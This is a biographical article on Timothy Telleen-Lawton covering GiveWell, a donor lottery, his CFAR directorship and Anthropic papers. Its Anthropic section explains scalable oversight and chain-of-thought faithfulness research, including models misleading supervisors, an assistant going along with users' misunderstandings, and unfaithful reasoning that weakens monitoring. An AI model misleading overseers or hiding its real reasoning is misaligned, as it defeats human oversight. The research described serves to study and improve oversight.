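# Timothy Telleen-Lawton: a career in effective altruism, rationality training and AI safety

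## Stanford, GiveWell and the first donor lottery (to 2020)

Timothy Telleen-Lawton is a researcher and nonprofit manager who has worked in charity evaluation, rationality training and AI safety. He spent about four years at the charity evaluator GiveWell, won the first donor lottery in the effective altruism community, and directed the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. He is listed with an Anthropic affiliation on a 2022 paper about supervising AI systems. More recently, he has co-hosted a podcast on whether effective altruism can be repaired and held a 2025 fellowship on AI tools for human reasoning.

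Most of Telleen-Lawton's career took place in two communities that share many members and a base in the San Francisco Bay Area. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The rationalist community, which grew largely around the website LessWrong, studies how to reason and decide better.

GiveWell is one of the institutions that EA donors rely on most. Former hedge fund analysts founded it in 2007, according to Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later*. Its staff research charities and recommend those they find most cost-effective. To do this, they estimate how many lives a programme saves or improves per dollar, as well as looking at its accounts. By GiveWell's own count, more than 150,000 donors have given over $2.6 billion based on its recommendations.

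### Four years at GiveWell

Telleen-Lawton holds a B.S. and an M.S. in Earth Systems from Stanford, according to CFAR's staff page. He also lobbied for the environmental group Environment America, wrote policy reports for the think tank Frontier Group and ran political campaign offices. According to the same page, he spent four years at GiveWell in research, operations and management. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013) lists him as on staff from April 2013 to January 2017, after a trial that began around January 2013.

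Telleen-Lawton first contributed to GiveWell in April 2011, two years before he worked there, when he met its co-founder Holden Karnofsky and suggested looking at GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty. He introduced Karnofsky by email to his old friend Paul Niehaus, a co-founder of GiveDirectly. GiveWell made GiveDirectly a top charity in November 2012. It discloses the friendship and states that Telleen-Lawton was not responsible for evaluating the charity.

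Telleen-Lawton joined GiveWell when it was small. It had 11 full-time staff at the start of 2014 and 18 a year later. GiveWell's *A Conversation with Steve Teles on June 12, 2013* (2013), notes of a call with a political scientist about immigration and climate policy, lists Telleen-Lawton as a Research Analyst. His posts on the GiveWell blog covered Development Media International (DMI), which broadcasts health advice on radio and television in developing countries, and a network that promotes iodised salt.

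In December 2013, when several colleagues were thinking of saving their donations for a better year, Telleen-Lawton (2013) argued against it in *Some considerations against saving for next year*. He granted that donors learn over time and that new opportunities appear. But he thought early donations had given GiveWell the legitimacy it needed to find better charities, and that the first dollars to reach a charity tend to do more than later ones. The best case he could see for waiting was that the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell had taken off its list, might return to it within the year after a single large distribution of bed nets.

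Finally, he argued that members of the movement should model a habit others could copy instead of trying to work out the perfect allocation, because most of its long-run effect might come from people who had not yet joined. The habit he proposed was "giving what you can each year, to the best opportunities you can find", and he thought members should have a strong reason before breaking it.

GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations* (2014) shows how he applied this. He followed the official allocation with two changes. He thought anyone who used GiveWell's research should send 5 to 10 per cent of their giving to GiveWell itself, and he wanted about 5 per cent to go to DMI. DMI and its funders had put several million dollars into a randomised trial of its impact, hoping and expecting to find an effect. He took their willingness to pay for the trial as a sign that the official estimate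 might be too low, though he agreed that GiveWell should leave this out of the formal analysis.

A year earlier, in GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations* (2013), he had written that he preferred to use several ways of deciding and compare their answers with his intuition, because relying on one long chain of logic seemed "unnecessarily risky". He added that when the public evidence for top charities was weaker, opportunities that a donor knew about privately became relatively more attractive. Both grants he later made with the lottery money went to opportunities he knew about privately.

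### The lottery of January 2017

In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw picks one donor to decide where all the money goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. Carl Shulman had promoted the idea among effective altruists. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed to run the first one through his donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the account holder recommends grants.

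The December 2016 plan set the prize at $100,000. Each $1,000 would buy 1 per cent of the possible numbers, Christiano would hold any that nobody bought, and 1 per cent of the prize would go to a charity of his choice as a fee. He changed the terms days before the draw. Christiano's *Donor lottery details* (2017) reduced the prize to $45,650, the total that 18 people had paid in. It also dropped the fee and divided all the numbers among the entrants, so one of them was certain to win. Entries ranged from $100 to Telleen-Lawton's $5,050.

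The random number came from a public source that no participant controlled, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's "randomness beacon", which publishes a new random string every minute. Christiano took the first ten hexadecimal (base 16) digits of the string for noon Pacific time on 15 January 2017, which allowed 16¹⁰, or 1,099,511,627,776, possible values. Telleen-Lawton's share of the pool was 5,050 ÷ 45,650, about 11.06 per cent, so he received the same share of the possible values. He was first in the table, so his block ran from zero to 121,632,721,144. The beacon produced 0CF7565C0F, which is 55,689,239,567 in decimal and within his block.

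Christiano also published a cryptographic hash of the terms before the draw so that people could detect tampering. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text.

The late change of terms may have determined who won. Under the December plan, $5,050 would have bought 5.05 per cent of the numbers. If that block had also started at zero, it would have ended near 55.53 billion, just below the number drawn.

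Entering a donor lottery does not change the amount a donor can expect to direct. Someone who puts *c* dollars into a pool of *P* dollars wins with probability *c*/*P* and then directs *P*, so the expected amount is (*c*/*P*) × *P* = *c*. Telleen-Lawton paid in $5,050 for an 11.06 per cent chance of directing $45,650, so his expected amount was also $5,050. An entrant therefore need not care much which charities the others favour, since on average no money moves from one person's choices to another's.

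The lottery does change how much research makes sense. Forty hours is a lot for a $5,000 gift but reasonable for a $45,000 one, and only the winner has to do the work. A bigger sum can also pay for things a small one cannot, such as the first salary at a new organisation. The reasoning fails where returns diminish quickly. A charity with a budget of $50,000 would probably prefer a certain $10,000 to a one-in-ten chance of $100,000.

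Jeff Kaufman, a longtime effective altruist donor, later doubted that winners would use the advantage. In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* (2022), he recalled having about as much to give from his own earnings as a lottery winner. He spent little time deciding where to give it, and that time did not change his views. He acknowledged that the case for lotteries was better in 2016, when far fewer people worked full time on allocating EA money. Telleen-Lawton, by contrast, reported that winning led him to look for projects that would do things differently because of his money, when he would otherwise have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew.

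### Two grants

He found the first in October 2017, when CFAR hired him as an instructor for two workshops near Prague, hosted by the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA). CZEA's members were running such an event for the first time, and they handled the venue, food, lodging and transport for about 30 participants and 10 staff at each workshop. At least one instructor thought they did this better than was typical in the Bay Area, where a CFAR employee usually ran operations.

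Telleen-Lawton posted his reasons under the lottery announcement, and they went beyond good logistics. The association had owed much of its success that year to a director who worked nearly full time for very little pay and had just left for a salaried job elsewhere. He expected its effectiveness to drop sharply without a replacement and believed money was the main obstacle to hiring one. He found the leaders observant and self-critical, and thought they had fewer links to funders than equally talented people elsewhere.

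He first planned to give $21,000, so that about $20,000 would arrive, enough for one salary for one year. The final figure was $25,000 because the organisation that passed the money on charged 8 per cent on transfers below $25,000 and 5 per cent on transfers of $25,000 or more. This reduced the fee from $1,680 to $1,250.

By the time of Telleen-Lawton's *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020), the association had gone from an all-volunteer group to one with a full-time position. It had also won further funding and helped organise a summer school on AI alignment, an AI safety research programme and a retreat for community builders. Telleen-Lawton believed that without his grant the change would have taken at least eight months longer. He based this estimate on conversations with Jan Kulveit, one of the association's leaders, and there is no independent evidence to check it against.

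He held the rest of the money until the pandemic. In late April 2020 a colleague told him about Epidemic Forecasting, a project by people from the EA and rationalist communities that combined epidemic models with human forecasters to advise decision-makers. He thought it would probably come to nothing but called it "an excellent gamble" because it might help governments that could not otherwise afford good forecasts handle the pandemic better. It might also demonstrate the value of forecasting, and it would give those involved quick feedback on whether their methods worked in practice.

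Speed also mattered because the project was deciding how many forecasters and software engineers to hire, and institutional funders might take much longer to commit. He gave the remaining $23,500 and some of his own money.

By August 2020 a Vox article had cited the project's research, and pharmaceutical companies seeking help designing vaccine trials had shortlisted the project. It was also raising money again. Kulveit, writing as Jan K in *What we tried*, later described a collective effort that included many EA researchers, a group advising the Czech government, and Epidemic Forecasting. He left AI alignment work for a full year to take part. In *How we failed* he contrasted the group's influence on Czech policy with the record of American rationalists, who he thought had achieved little despite being only a few contacts away from the top public health institutions. This is a participant's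 account, but it suggests that the second grant reached people whom at least one government listened to.

### The debrief of August 2020

Telleen-Lawton was working at CFAR when he published the debrief, and he said the lottery was an independent project. Distributing the money had taken a little over three years, and he thought the delay might have been a significant drawback. He attributed it to the size of the sum, because with $45,650 to give he was no longer content to support well-known organisations that large funders already covered. He had held about half of his winnings for more than three years, although in 2013 he had told other donors to give every year.

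He called it his clearest mistake not to have put the money in an index fund of large American companies, where he kept most of his own savings until February 2020. The two grants add up to $48,500, almost $3,000 more than the prize, and he reckoned that the index fund would have added at least $5,000 on top of that. He thought his biggest mistake was probably doing so little to advertise that he was looking for projects. Neither grantee knew until he or a friend found them.

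His main conclusion was that individual donors giving five- or six-figure sums might have more of a niche than he had expected, at least if they were well placed to hear of projects before institutions did. He had found two such projects in three years and guessed that he could find at least one a year. He then invited proposals for projects with leaders who had a track record, little risk of harm and some reason to prefer an individual donor, such as urgency.

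Several organisations replied in the comments, including Rethink Priorities, Effective Thesis and AI Safety Camp. Their replies give some support to his regret about not advertising sooner. Another reader argued for the niche on the grounds that large funders often refuse to cover more than part of a budget, so an individual's gift can allow them to give more.

Telleen-Lawton had written that living in the Bay Area made him much more likely to hear of unfunded projects. A commenter in Sweden objected, suspecting with low confidence that projects outside the hubs had a harder time getting funded, because even official funding depended mostly on contacts and so went mostly to the hubs. One reply pointed out that both of Telleen-Lawton's grants had gone to projects outside the Bay Area, and that connections there could help a donor learn about work abroad. Another defended the hubs, arguing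 that many projects depend on having competent people nearby.

The way he found his grantees fits the commenter's suspicion better than the first reply suggests. He met one while teaching for CFAR and heard of the other from a colleague, and Kulveit was a leading figure in both. Telleen-Lawton himself responded by asking how many worthwhile projects never get funded, and whether funding too many would do any harm beyond the money spent. He suspected that the argument about hubs would "sort of fade away" once people had answers to those questions.

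## Directing the Center for Applied Rationality (2018 to about 2021)

CFAR's main offering was a four-day workshop with four follow-up calls. Most workshops had around 32 participants, according to Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Instructors taught techniques such as "murphyjitsu", in which a person imagines that a plan has failed, asks what probably went wrong and changes the plan to prevent it. A "trigger-action plan", which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties an action to a specific cue. In "double crux", two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. CFAR said the workshops were open to everyone and had more than a thousand alumni.

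Many of those alumni, and many staff, had come to believe that clearer thinking could make an especially large difference to existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), such as those from AI. CFAR therefore spent many of its coaching hours finding promising mathematicians and programmers and steering them towards organisations that worked on these risks.

A staff member gave a fuller argument in CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public Q&A on LessWrong. People usually check their thinking against experience or received wisdom, but neither helps much in predicting what very advanced AI would do, so they have to rely more on reasoning. Taking the prospect of such AI seriously can also disorient them. Some wonder whether it is still acceptable to spend money on themselves, and some lose interest in their friends' problems, which seem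 so small in comparison. CFAR wanted to help people think about AI without losing their common sense, and staff had been joking for months about renaming it the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios".

### From participant to director

Telleen-Lawton first attended a CFAR workshop around the end of 2015, while he was still at GiveWell. By February 2018 he had been an instructor for more than a year, so he must have begun teaching around the time he left GiveWell. That was well before the two Prague workshops of October 2017, which led to his grant to the Czech association.

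CFAR announced Telleen-Lawton's appointment as executive director on 27 February 2018, in a message from his predecessor, Pete Michaud. Michaud wrote that he had joined to make CFAR strong and stable, and could move on now that it was healthy and well funded. He said the team had worked out together what leadership and structure would suit it best. He credited Telleen-Lawton with "management discipline" and an unusual mix of "process obsession and open-hearted exploration". He thought these qualities would help CFAR stop fighting for survival and start refining its work, without giving up its more speculative side.

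Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had supported CFAR since 2016, had also seen management as a weakness. Rice and Naik quote it as having "some doubts about CFAR's management and operations". This outside view is useful because a departing director writing to supporters has reason to present a handover favorably.

Michaud stayed on as an adviser, and Anna Salamon, a co-founder, remained president and chair of the board. Salamon later said she had taken a less active role under Michaud. By December 2019 she was closely involved in strategy again and expected to decide CFAR's plans with Telleen-Lawton and the others, so he did not set its direction alone in these years.

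### A venue and a funding gap

CFAR was well funded when he took over. It had just raised $768,000 from individual donors, its best result so far, and Open Philanthropy had renewed its support with $1 million over two years. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, had given $800,000 for the down payment on a permanent venue. Michaud expected owning a building to let CFAR run more programmes at a much lower cost. The venue was in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, and three of Telleen-Lawton's colleagues led several months of renovation in 2018.

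That September, CFAR disbanded a volunteer council that handled disputes among its alumni. The council had made poor decisions about a community member who faced allegations of serious harm. Telleen-Lawton apologised to those involved. He wrote that if CFAR had given the council too little support and oversight, "that is our fault and not the fault of the volunteer council members". In its January 2019 newsletter, which he signed, CFAR described its efforts to understand its mistakes and reduce the risk of further harm. He published a review of the case that March.

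CFAR ran no fundraiser in 2018 because of the controversy, which left it short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists an unrestricted grant of $150,000 to CFAR, which helped it get through the next few months without major cuts. CFAR's next fundraiser, in December 2019, raised $225,552, just above its target of $200,000 but less than a third of what donors had given two years earlier.

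### More work on AI

Under Telleen-Lawton, CFAR devoted more of its workshops to AI risk without running more overall. In its year-end progress report, CFAR (2019) said that its total workshop-days had stayed roughly constant for three years. But since 2018, about a third of staff time had gone to AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a workshop series it ran with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. The first workshop took place in February 2018, the month of the handover, so the shift had begun before he took charge. Seven more followed that year.

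The workshops combined lessons on reasoning with discussion of AI forecasts, the main technical problems and possible lines of research. Many participants spent a few days at a workshop, returned to their jobs or studies for some months to digest the material, and then attended another.

Salamon described one of the central lessons as the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge consists of claims that people can state, check piece by piece and pass on. Tacit knowledge lets people do things they cannot fully explain, such as riding a bicycle. In mathematics, knowledge of whether a proof is valid is explicit, but a sense of which theorems are worth proving is largely tacit. She thought that people who dismissed their hunches could not do early-stage research, and that people who treated hunches as established facts would end up with false beliefs. The workshops tried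 to teach participants to take a hunch seriously enough to develop and test it.

Staff said these programmes had helped train "a sizable number" of MIRI's recruits and a smaller number of people who went elsewhere. They gave no count in the thread, and some of these people might have entered the field anyway.

CFAR and MIRI also ran a summer programme for people interested in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. CFAR's *August newsletter* reported that 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers spent 14 days at Bodega Bay in 2019. Paul Christiano, who had run the donor lottery, was one of the visiting speakers. Salamon said that the programme had produced some very good research staff but also most of CFAR's "least stable people". She had come to think that weeks of intense self-examination could harm people who had no ordinary work in which to test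 the changes they had made. CFAR planned to replace the programme with repeated shorter workshops.

The general workshops, alumni reunions and alumni courses together took up about 30 per cent of staff workshop-days in 2018 and 2019. Effective altruists often asked why CFAR kept running them when the AI programmes seemed more important. One staff member answered that CFAR needed to test its techniques on many kinds of people, who would say when an idea seemed terrible or disrupted their lives. If CFAR worked only with AI researchers, its methods might end up suiting only them.

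CFAR also began training new instructors in 2019. The trainees attended several weekend workshops, but one of the programme's designers thought the work they did between workshops mattered most. Each trainee chose a part of reasoning that they cared about but had not mastered, and investigated it at home. Dan Keys, who had worked at CFAR since 2012, thought the training helped the new team begin performing well at a general workshop that July. That year CFAR also spun off its European summer programme as a separate organisation under Jan Kulveit, whom Telleen-Lawton knew from the Czech association.

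### Telleen-Lawton's answers in December 2019

The question-and-answer thread accompanied the December fundraiser and drew 329 comments. Staff answered as individuals and sometimes disagreed. Telleen-Lawton's own contributions were short.

Duncan Sabien had held an influential post at CFAR for three years before leaving full-time work there in autumn 2018. Someone asked Telleen-Lawton about a Facebook post in which Sabien predicted that CFAR would change considerably without him. Telleen-Lawton thought it reasonable for Sabien to separate his reputation from whatever CFAR did next. He said the workshops had changed less than he had feared, but that filling the gap took attention away from other work and CFAR had not replaced everything Sabien brought. He also thought Sabien was right to be frustrated that so much of his knowledge had been lost, and called himself "the person best positioned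 to have caused a better outcome".

Sabien replied that his prediction had been as much about strategy, research and internal culture as about workshops. The objection was fair, since Telleen-Lawton had mostly judged the change by the workshops. Salamon, who addressed more of these areas, thought CFAR had become more accountable since Sabien left and guessed that communication with staff had improved overall, though staff had done very little to revise the workshop handbook. She added that she might be unable to see what was missing.

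Another questioner asked whether CFAR used its own techniques to run itself, and whether it outperformed similar organisations as a result. One colleague gave examples from daily work, such as asking in meetings who would carry out a decision and when the group would check on it. Sabien remembered some informal use but had rarely seen anyone work through a technique with pen and paper. Telleen-Lawton said that all the answers so far rang true to him, and asked Sabien whether he recognised the scenes his colleagues described. Sabien said he did, and attributed the difference to reasonable disagreement about which techniques were worth using and when. Telleen-Lawton did not address whether the techniques made CFAR perform better.

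He also joined a discussion of how soon the leaders of CFAR and MIRI expected very advanced AI. The discussion had turned to an anonymous post about Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. Telleen-Lawton advised against taking the post too seriously. He said he knew Amodei personally and did not recognise the motives the post attributed to him.

### The dispute over CFAR's direction

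Ben Pace, a LessWrong writer who had attended CFAR events, feared that CFAR was losing touch with the standards of the rationalist community. He guessed that at least a quarter of the people at recent events had not read the Sequences, the Eliezer Yudkowsky essays on which much of LessWrong is based. Many of them seemed to feel no need to turn what they learned into explicit ideas that others could check and build on. He thought CFAR had begun to resemble a private business whose know-how never reaches the public. He was particularly wary of practices such as circling, a group exercise in which people describe what they are feeling and what they notice in each other. He guessed that a research group could explore such practices for perhaps five years before it had to write up its findings. He still thought CFAR had done a great deal of good and that donors should fund it.

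Adam Scholl, an instructor, replied that CFAR aimed more to help create scientists than to do science. He said that researchers often cannot put their early intuitions into words, so they might benefit from getting better at sensing what a colleague finds promising, a skill that circling seemed to train. Scholl admitted that CFAR had employed a few people who seemed to value circling for its own sake and sometimes discussed it in ways that felt "epistemically unhealthy" to him. He added that CFAR now did much less circling, partly because Michaud had left.

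Others conceded more, and one called Pace's question the best so far and said CFAR already intended to move in the direction he wanted. Of nine staff, five had read the Sequences, two had read about a third of them and two had read little. CFAR planned to give staff sabbatical months in 2020, partly so they could catch up on this reading. It also announced that it would publish its handbook, and later did. It had long withheld the handbook for fear that people would learn weaker versions of the techniques from a text.

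In a related argument about evidence, one member of the CFAR team compared its knowledge to a carpenter's, which comes from long practice and trial and error. A critic answered that anyone can inspect a carpenter's cabinet, whereas CFAR struggled to show anything comparable. CFAR tracked some results, but staff said they wished they did more of this. Without better data, outsiders had to rely largely on the word of participants.

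Telleen-Lawton recommended *Metaphors We Live By*, by George Lakoff and Mark Johnson. Reading it in college had helped him see that some important kinds of knowledge are not explicit. The recommendation suggests some sympathy with CFAR's interest in tacit skills, though he did not offer it as a reply to Pace. A contractor recalled him calling research "the beating heart" of the organisation.

### The end of the directorship

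In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR an "exit grant" of $375,000, enough for about a year of operations. Then the pandemic stopped large gatherings. In June CFAR announced a sabbatical, during which staff read and considered whether to offer online workshops, mentor people by video or help other organisations. By late September it was testing a coaching programme, according to Rice and Naik.

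No public source gives the date Telleen-Lawton stopped being director. He was still working at CFAR in August 2020, when he published his account of the donor lottery, and he started at Anthropic in 2021.

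## Anthropic and the 2022 paper on supervising AI systems

Anthropic is the AI company that develops the Claude models. Most of the evidence about Telleen-Lawton's work there comes from the author lists of its research papers, including Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. According to a note on the paper's first page, all authors did the work while at Anthropic except where marked, and Telleen-Lawton's name is unmarked. A July 2023 paper has a similar note, so he seems to have stayed until at least about the middle of that year. No public source gives his title, duties or the date he left. In 2024 his short biography on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, referred only to "a variety of EA orgs".

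There is no public account of how he was hired either. He already knew Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, but there is no evidence that this played a part.

He came closest to explaining how he chose jobs in a comment on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in the early 2020s. Replying to a post about career planning, he wrote that since college he had come to care less about planning and more about finding "a thing that deeply excites me". He said he tended to underperform in jobs that looked good on paper if the daily work did not excite him. When something did absorb him, he did his current job better and usually found a better one next, often with an impact he could not have foreseen.

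He worried that reading such a post in college might have harmed him by adding to the moral pressure to choose well and quickly. But he expected planning to help people who already knew what they wanted or had chosen a well-established path, and he thought moving between industries might have suited him better than it would suit someone with a natural technical specialty. He named no employer in the comment, so it is a general view rather than an explanation of his move to Anthropic. He seems to have kept this view, since he later called "Flow" his "North Star" in the podcast post *Austin Chen on winning and SBF*.

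### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors

In 2022 Anthropic trained its assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The method depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. If a model's knowledge of a subject exceeds theirs, they may reward an answer that is persuasive but wrong.

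Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising such systems. Bowman and colleagues wanted people to be able to label, reward or criticise a model's work reliably, even once models perform about as well as humans on most tasks. The methods would also have to work if a model had important knowledge its supervisors lacked, or was trying to mislead them.

This was hard to study in 2022 because no AI system broadly exceeded human abilities. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed a workaround called sandwiching, but nobody had tested it. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than a typical person but less so than an expert. Non-experts then try to get the model to do the task reliably, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts only check the results at the end.

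Cotra's example was medical advice. A large language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with discredited studies and uninformed social media posts. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only sound advice without consulting a doctor or textbook. They would be in roughly the position that everyone may be in with more advanced AI, except that doctors could catch the model's mistakes before a patient acted on them.

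The design depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. A model counts as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on good examples, would make it perform well. It is misaligned if it is capable of the task but performs badly when simply asked to do it. The non-experts are therefore trying to draw out knowledge and skills that the model already has.

In a full research programme, the non-experts would keep adjusting the model until they were satisfied with it. Experts would compare the result with a model they had supervised themselves, and the researchers would improve the technique and start again. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check the result when a system outperforms every expert.

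Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. They kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but could not retrain it. They argued that this lost little, because if people can reliably get good answers through conversation, developers can later use those answers as training data. They also replaced the experts with existing answer keys. This made the experiment much easier to run, but it limited the study to questions with known answers and meant they could not measure how well the model might have done under expert supervision.

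### The experiment

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Anthropic had trained it with RLHF to be helpful. Participants used it on multiple-choice questions from two existing tests:

- MMLU consists largely of questions from practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals. Many need specialist knowledge.
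- QuALITY tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find what mattered.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone, without web search. They gave a confidence level with every answer and then saw the correct answer. They could also wipe the assistant's memory of the conversation, which helped because the assistant tended to stay consistent with what it had said, often shaping later replies to fit an earlier mistake.

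| Accuracy (per cent) | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or untimed readers, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

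To get the best result from the model alone, the researchers had it write out its reasoning 20 times for each question. A second model, trained to predict human preferences, chose the best attempt, and the first model based its answer on that. People working with the model still scored about 10 percentage points higher on both tests. They also beat their unaided scores by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. With 100 questions per condition, sampling error is around 4 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

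According to their notes, participants working on MMLU learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it for definitions before showing it the whole question. Some put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation each time, which exposed inconsistencies that a single answer would have hidden. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and then searched the story to check them. The assistant usually accepted corrections, which helped when the participant was right, but it sometimes went along with a participant's misunderstanding.

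The weighted vote combined the four participants' answers according to their confidence. Someone who chose B with 60 per cent confidence counted as giving B a probability of 0.6 and each of the other three options about 0.13. The researchers multiplied the four people's probabilities for each option and took the option with the highest product:

score(*a*) = *p*₁(*a*) × *p*₂(*a*) × *p*₃(*a*) × *p*₄(*a*)

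A participant who was guessing gave every option a probability of 0.25, which had no effect on the outcome, while one who was certain had a large effect. Suppose two people choose B at 60 per cent, one chooses A with certainty (which the researchers entered as 99 per cent) and the fourth guesses. A wins by about 15 to 1, even though more people chose B.

That makes overconfidence harmful, and on MMLU the assistant seems to have encouraged it. Average confidence rose from 54 per cent when participants worked alone to 80 per cent with the assistant, while accuracy rose from 57 to 75, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. The vote reached the maximum confidence on 84 of the 100 assisted MMLU questions, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong. Participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims from the assistant because they knew too little to object.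 On QuALITY, where they could check the story, their confidence and accuracy with the assistant were close, at 75 and 77 per cent.

Bowman and colleagues considered the results too weak to justify using the method where the stakes are high. They also dropped the best participant from each test, so the scores cover four people instead of five. Working alone, these two had scored 84 per cent on MMLU and 89 per cent on QuALITY, far above the others and above the model's best results. Keeping them would have broken the rule that participants must know less than the model, but removing them made it harder to see cases where the assistant did not help. Both had also scored higher alone than the remaining four did by voting with the assistant, although on different questions.

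Showing participants the correct answers also made the task easier than real oversight, where people have to decide for themselves when a method is reliable enough to use. The researchers found little sign that participants learned from the feedback, since accuracy with the assistant improved by an average of only 0.7 per cent between the first and second halves. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model's training data probably included something close to the task. The assistant made mistakes but was not trained to deceive, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a model that is trying to mislead people.

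The researchers saw the experiment as a simple baseline for more ambitious methods, such as debate and amplification. In debate, a model argues for and against an answer while a person judges. This would be a harder test than ordinary conversation because the model has an incentive to make the most convincing case for a wrong answer. In amplification, people use AI assistance to supervise a stronger model. Paul Christiano, the organiser of the donor lottery, proposed amplification with two colleagues in 2018.

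### What Telleen-Lawton contributed

Telleen-Lawton is one of the paper's 47 authors. Sam Bowman led the project, wrote much of the paper and did the experimental work not credited to others. Jeeyoon Hyun built the interface, Ethan Perez developed the method behind the best model-only result, and three people at Surge AI managed the participants. Jared Kaplan and Ben Mann oversaw the project.

The contribution statement credits the remaining authors, including Telleen-Lawton, with helping to develop the "otherwise-unpublished models or infrastructure" that made the study possible. He is not in either of the two groups that the paper identifies as core contributors. The credit is evidence that his work supported Anthropic's research, but not that he designed the study or ran any part of it.

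His credits on other Anthropic papers are similarly general. He is an author of *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which took a different approach to the same problem by having AI do much of the supervising. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", had a model criticise and revise its own answers to harmful requests, and trained it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of new answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements of harm in a further round of training. Humans still judged helpfulness. People who compared answers found the resulting assistant less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than earlier ones trained on human feedback. The contribution statement lists no specific task for Telleen-Lawton, but the acknowledgements thank him and others for their "help and support", which is unusual for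 someone already named as an author.

He was also an author of *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, February 2023), again with a general credit for models. The researchers asked models to avoid bias and found that those with at least 22 billion parameters could do so. Telling the largest model to avoid stereotypes, then having it reason in writing about how to do so, cut one measure of bias by 84 per cent. Later work disputes both the threshold and the interpretation. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) reports the same ability in smaller models, while *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models lack moral sensitivity and make poor use of outside feedback.

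*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, July 2023) examined whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model probably had not relied on the reasoning. On seven of eight tests, written reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion, though the larger model may have been better able to answer without it. The researchers could not independently observe what happened inside either model, so the tests could reveal some kinds of unfaithful reasoning but could not prove that any reasoning was faithful. Tamera Lanham did all the experimental work, and Telleen-Lawton again shares a general credit for models, infrastructure or other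 contributions.

Faithfulness has since become more important to oversight. *Position* (2026) describes growing interest in monitoring advanced models by reading their reasoning, and warns that the reasoning can mislead. The link with model size now looks weaker than it did in 2023. Young (2026), as summarised in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), tested 12 models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and found that training method predicted faithfulness better than size did. The same review cites evidence that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without reducing its accuracy. A developer could therefore make a model harder to supervise while maintaining or improving its answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) also reviews evidence that faithfulness varies with the task, so a good result on one kind of question may not carry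 over to another. One remedy proposed in *Position* is to use the tests for training. If a model states that some detail decided its answer, researchers change that detail, check whether the answer changes as the stated reasoning implies, and train the model to make the two agree.

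## The argument over effective altruism and the work on human reasoning (2024 to 2026)

In October 2024 Telleen-Lawton and Elizabeth Van Nostrand released a 35-minute conversation in which each tried to change the other's mind about effective altruism. Van Nostrand, who writes about science and reasoning on the blog Aceso Under Glass, had announced on Facebook about five months earlier that she was leaving the movement. Telleen-Lawton had stayed in it since his GiveWell years. He was curious why she had left, and she thought her reasons applied to him too.

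### Van Nostrand's case for leaving

Her complaint was about truthseeking, the habit of trying to find out what is true even when the answer is inconvenient. She had been vaguely worried for years but could not state her concerns clearly enough to publish. Then she found a case where she could collect data. Many effective altruists avoid meat or all animal products for the animals' sake. She thought some advocates denied that this could harm people's health, and that others in the movement did not challenge them.

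She won a grant, arranged nutritional tests and found serious problems, "not in everyone, but enough that people should have been concerned". She published the results along with essays on what had gone wrong in the debate. In her view the criticism had no effect, and this did as much as the original problem to persuade her that the movement could not correct itself.

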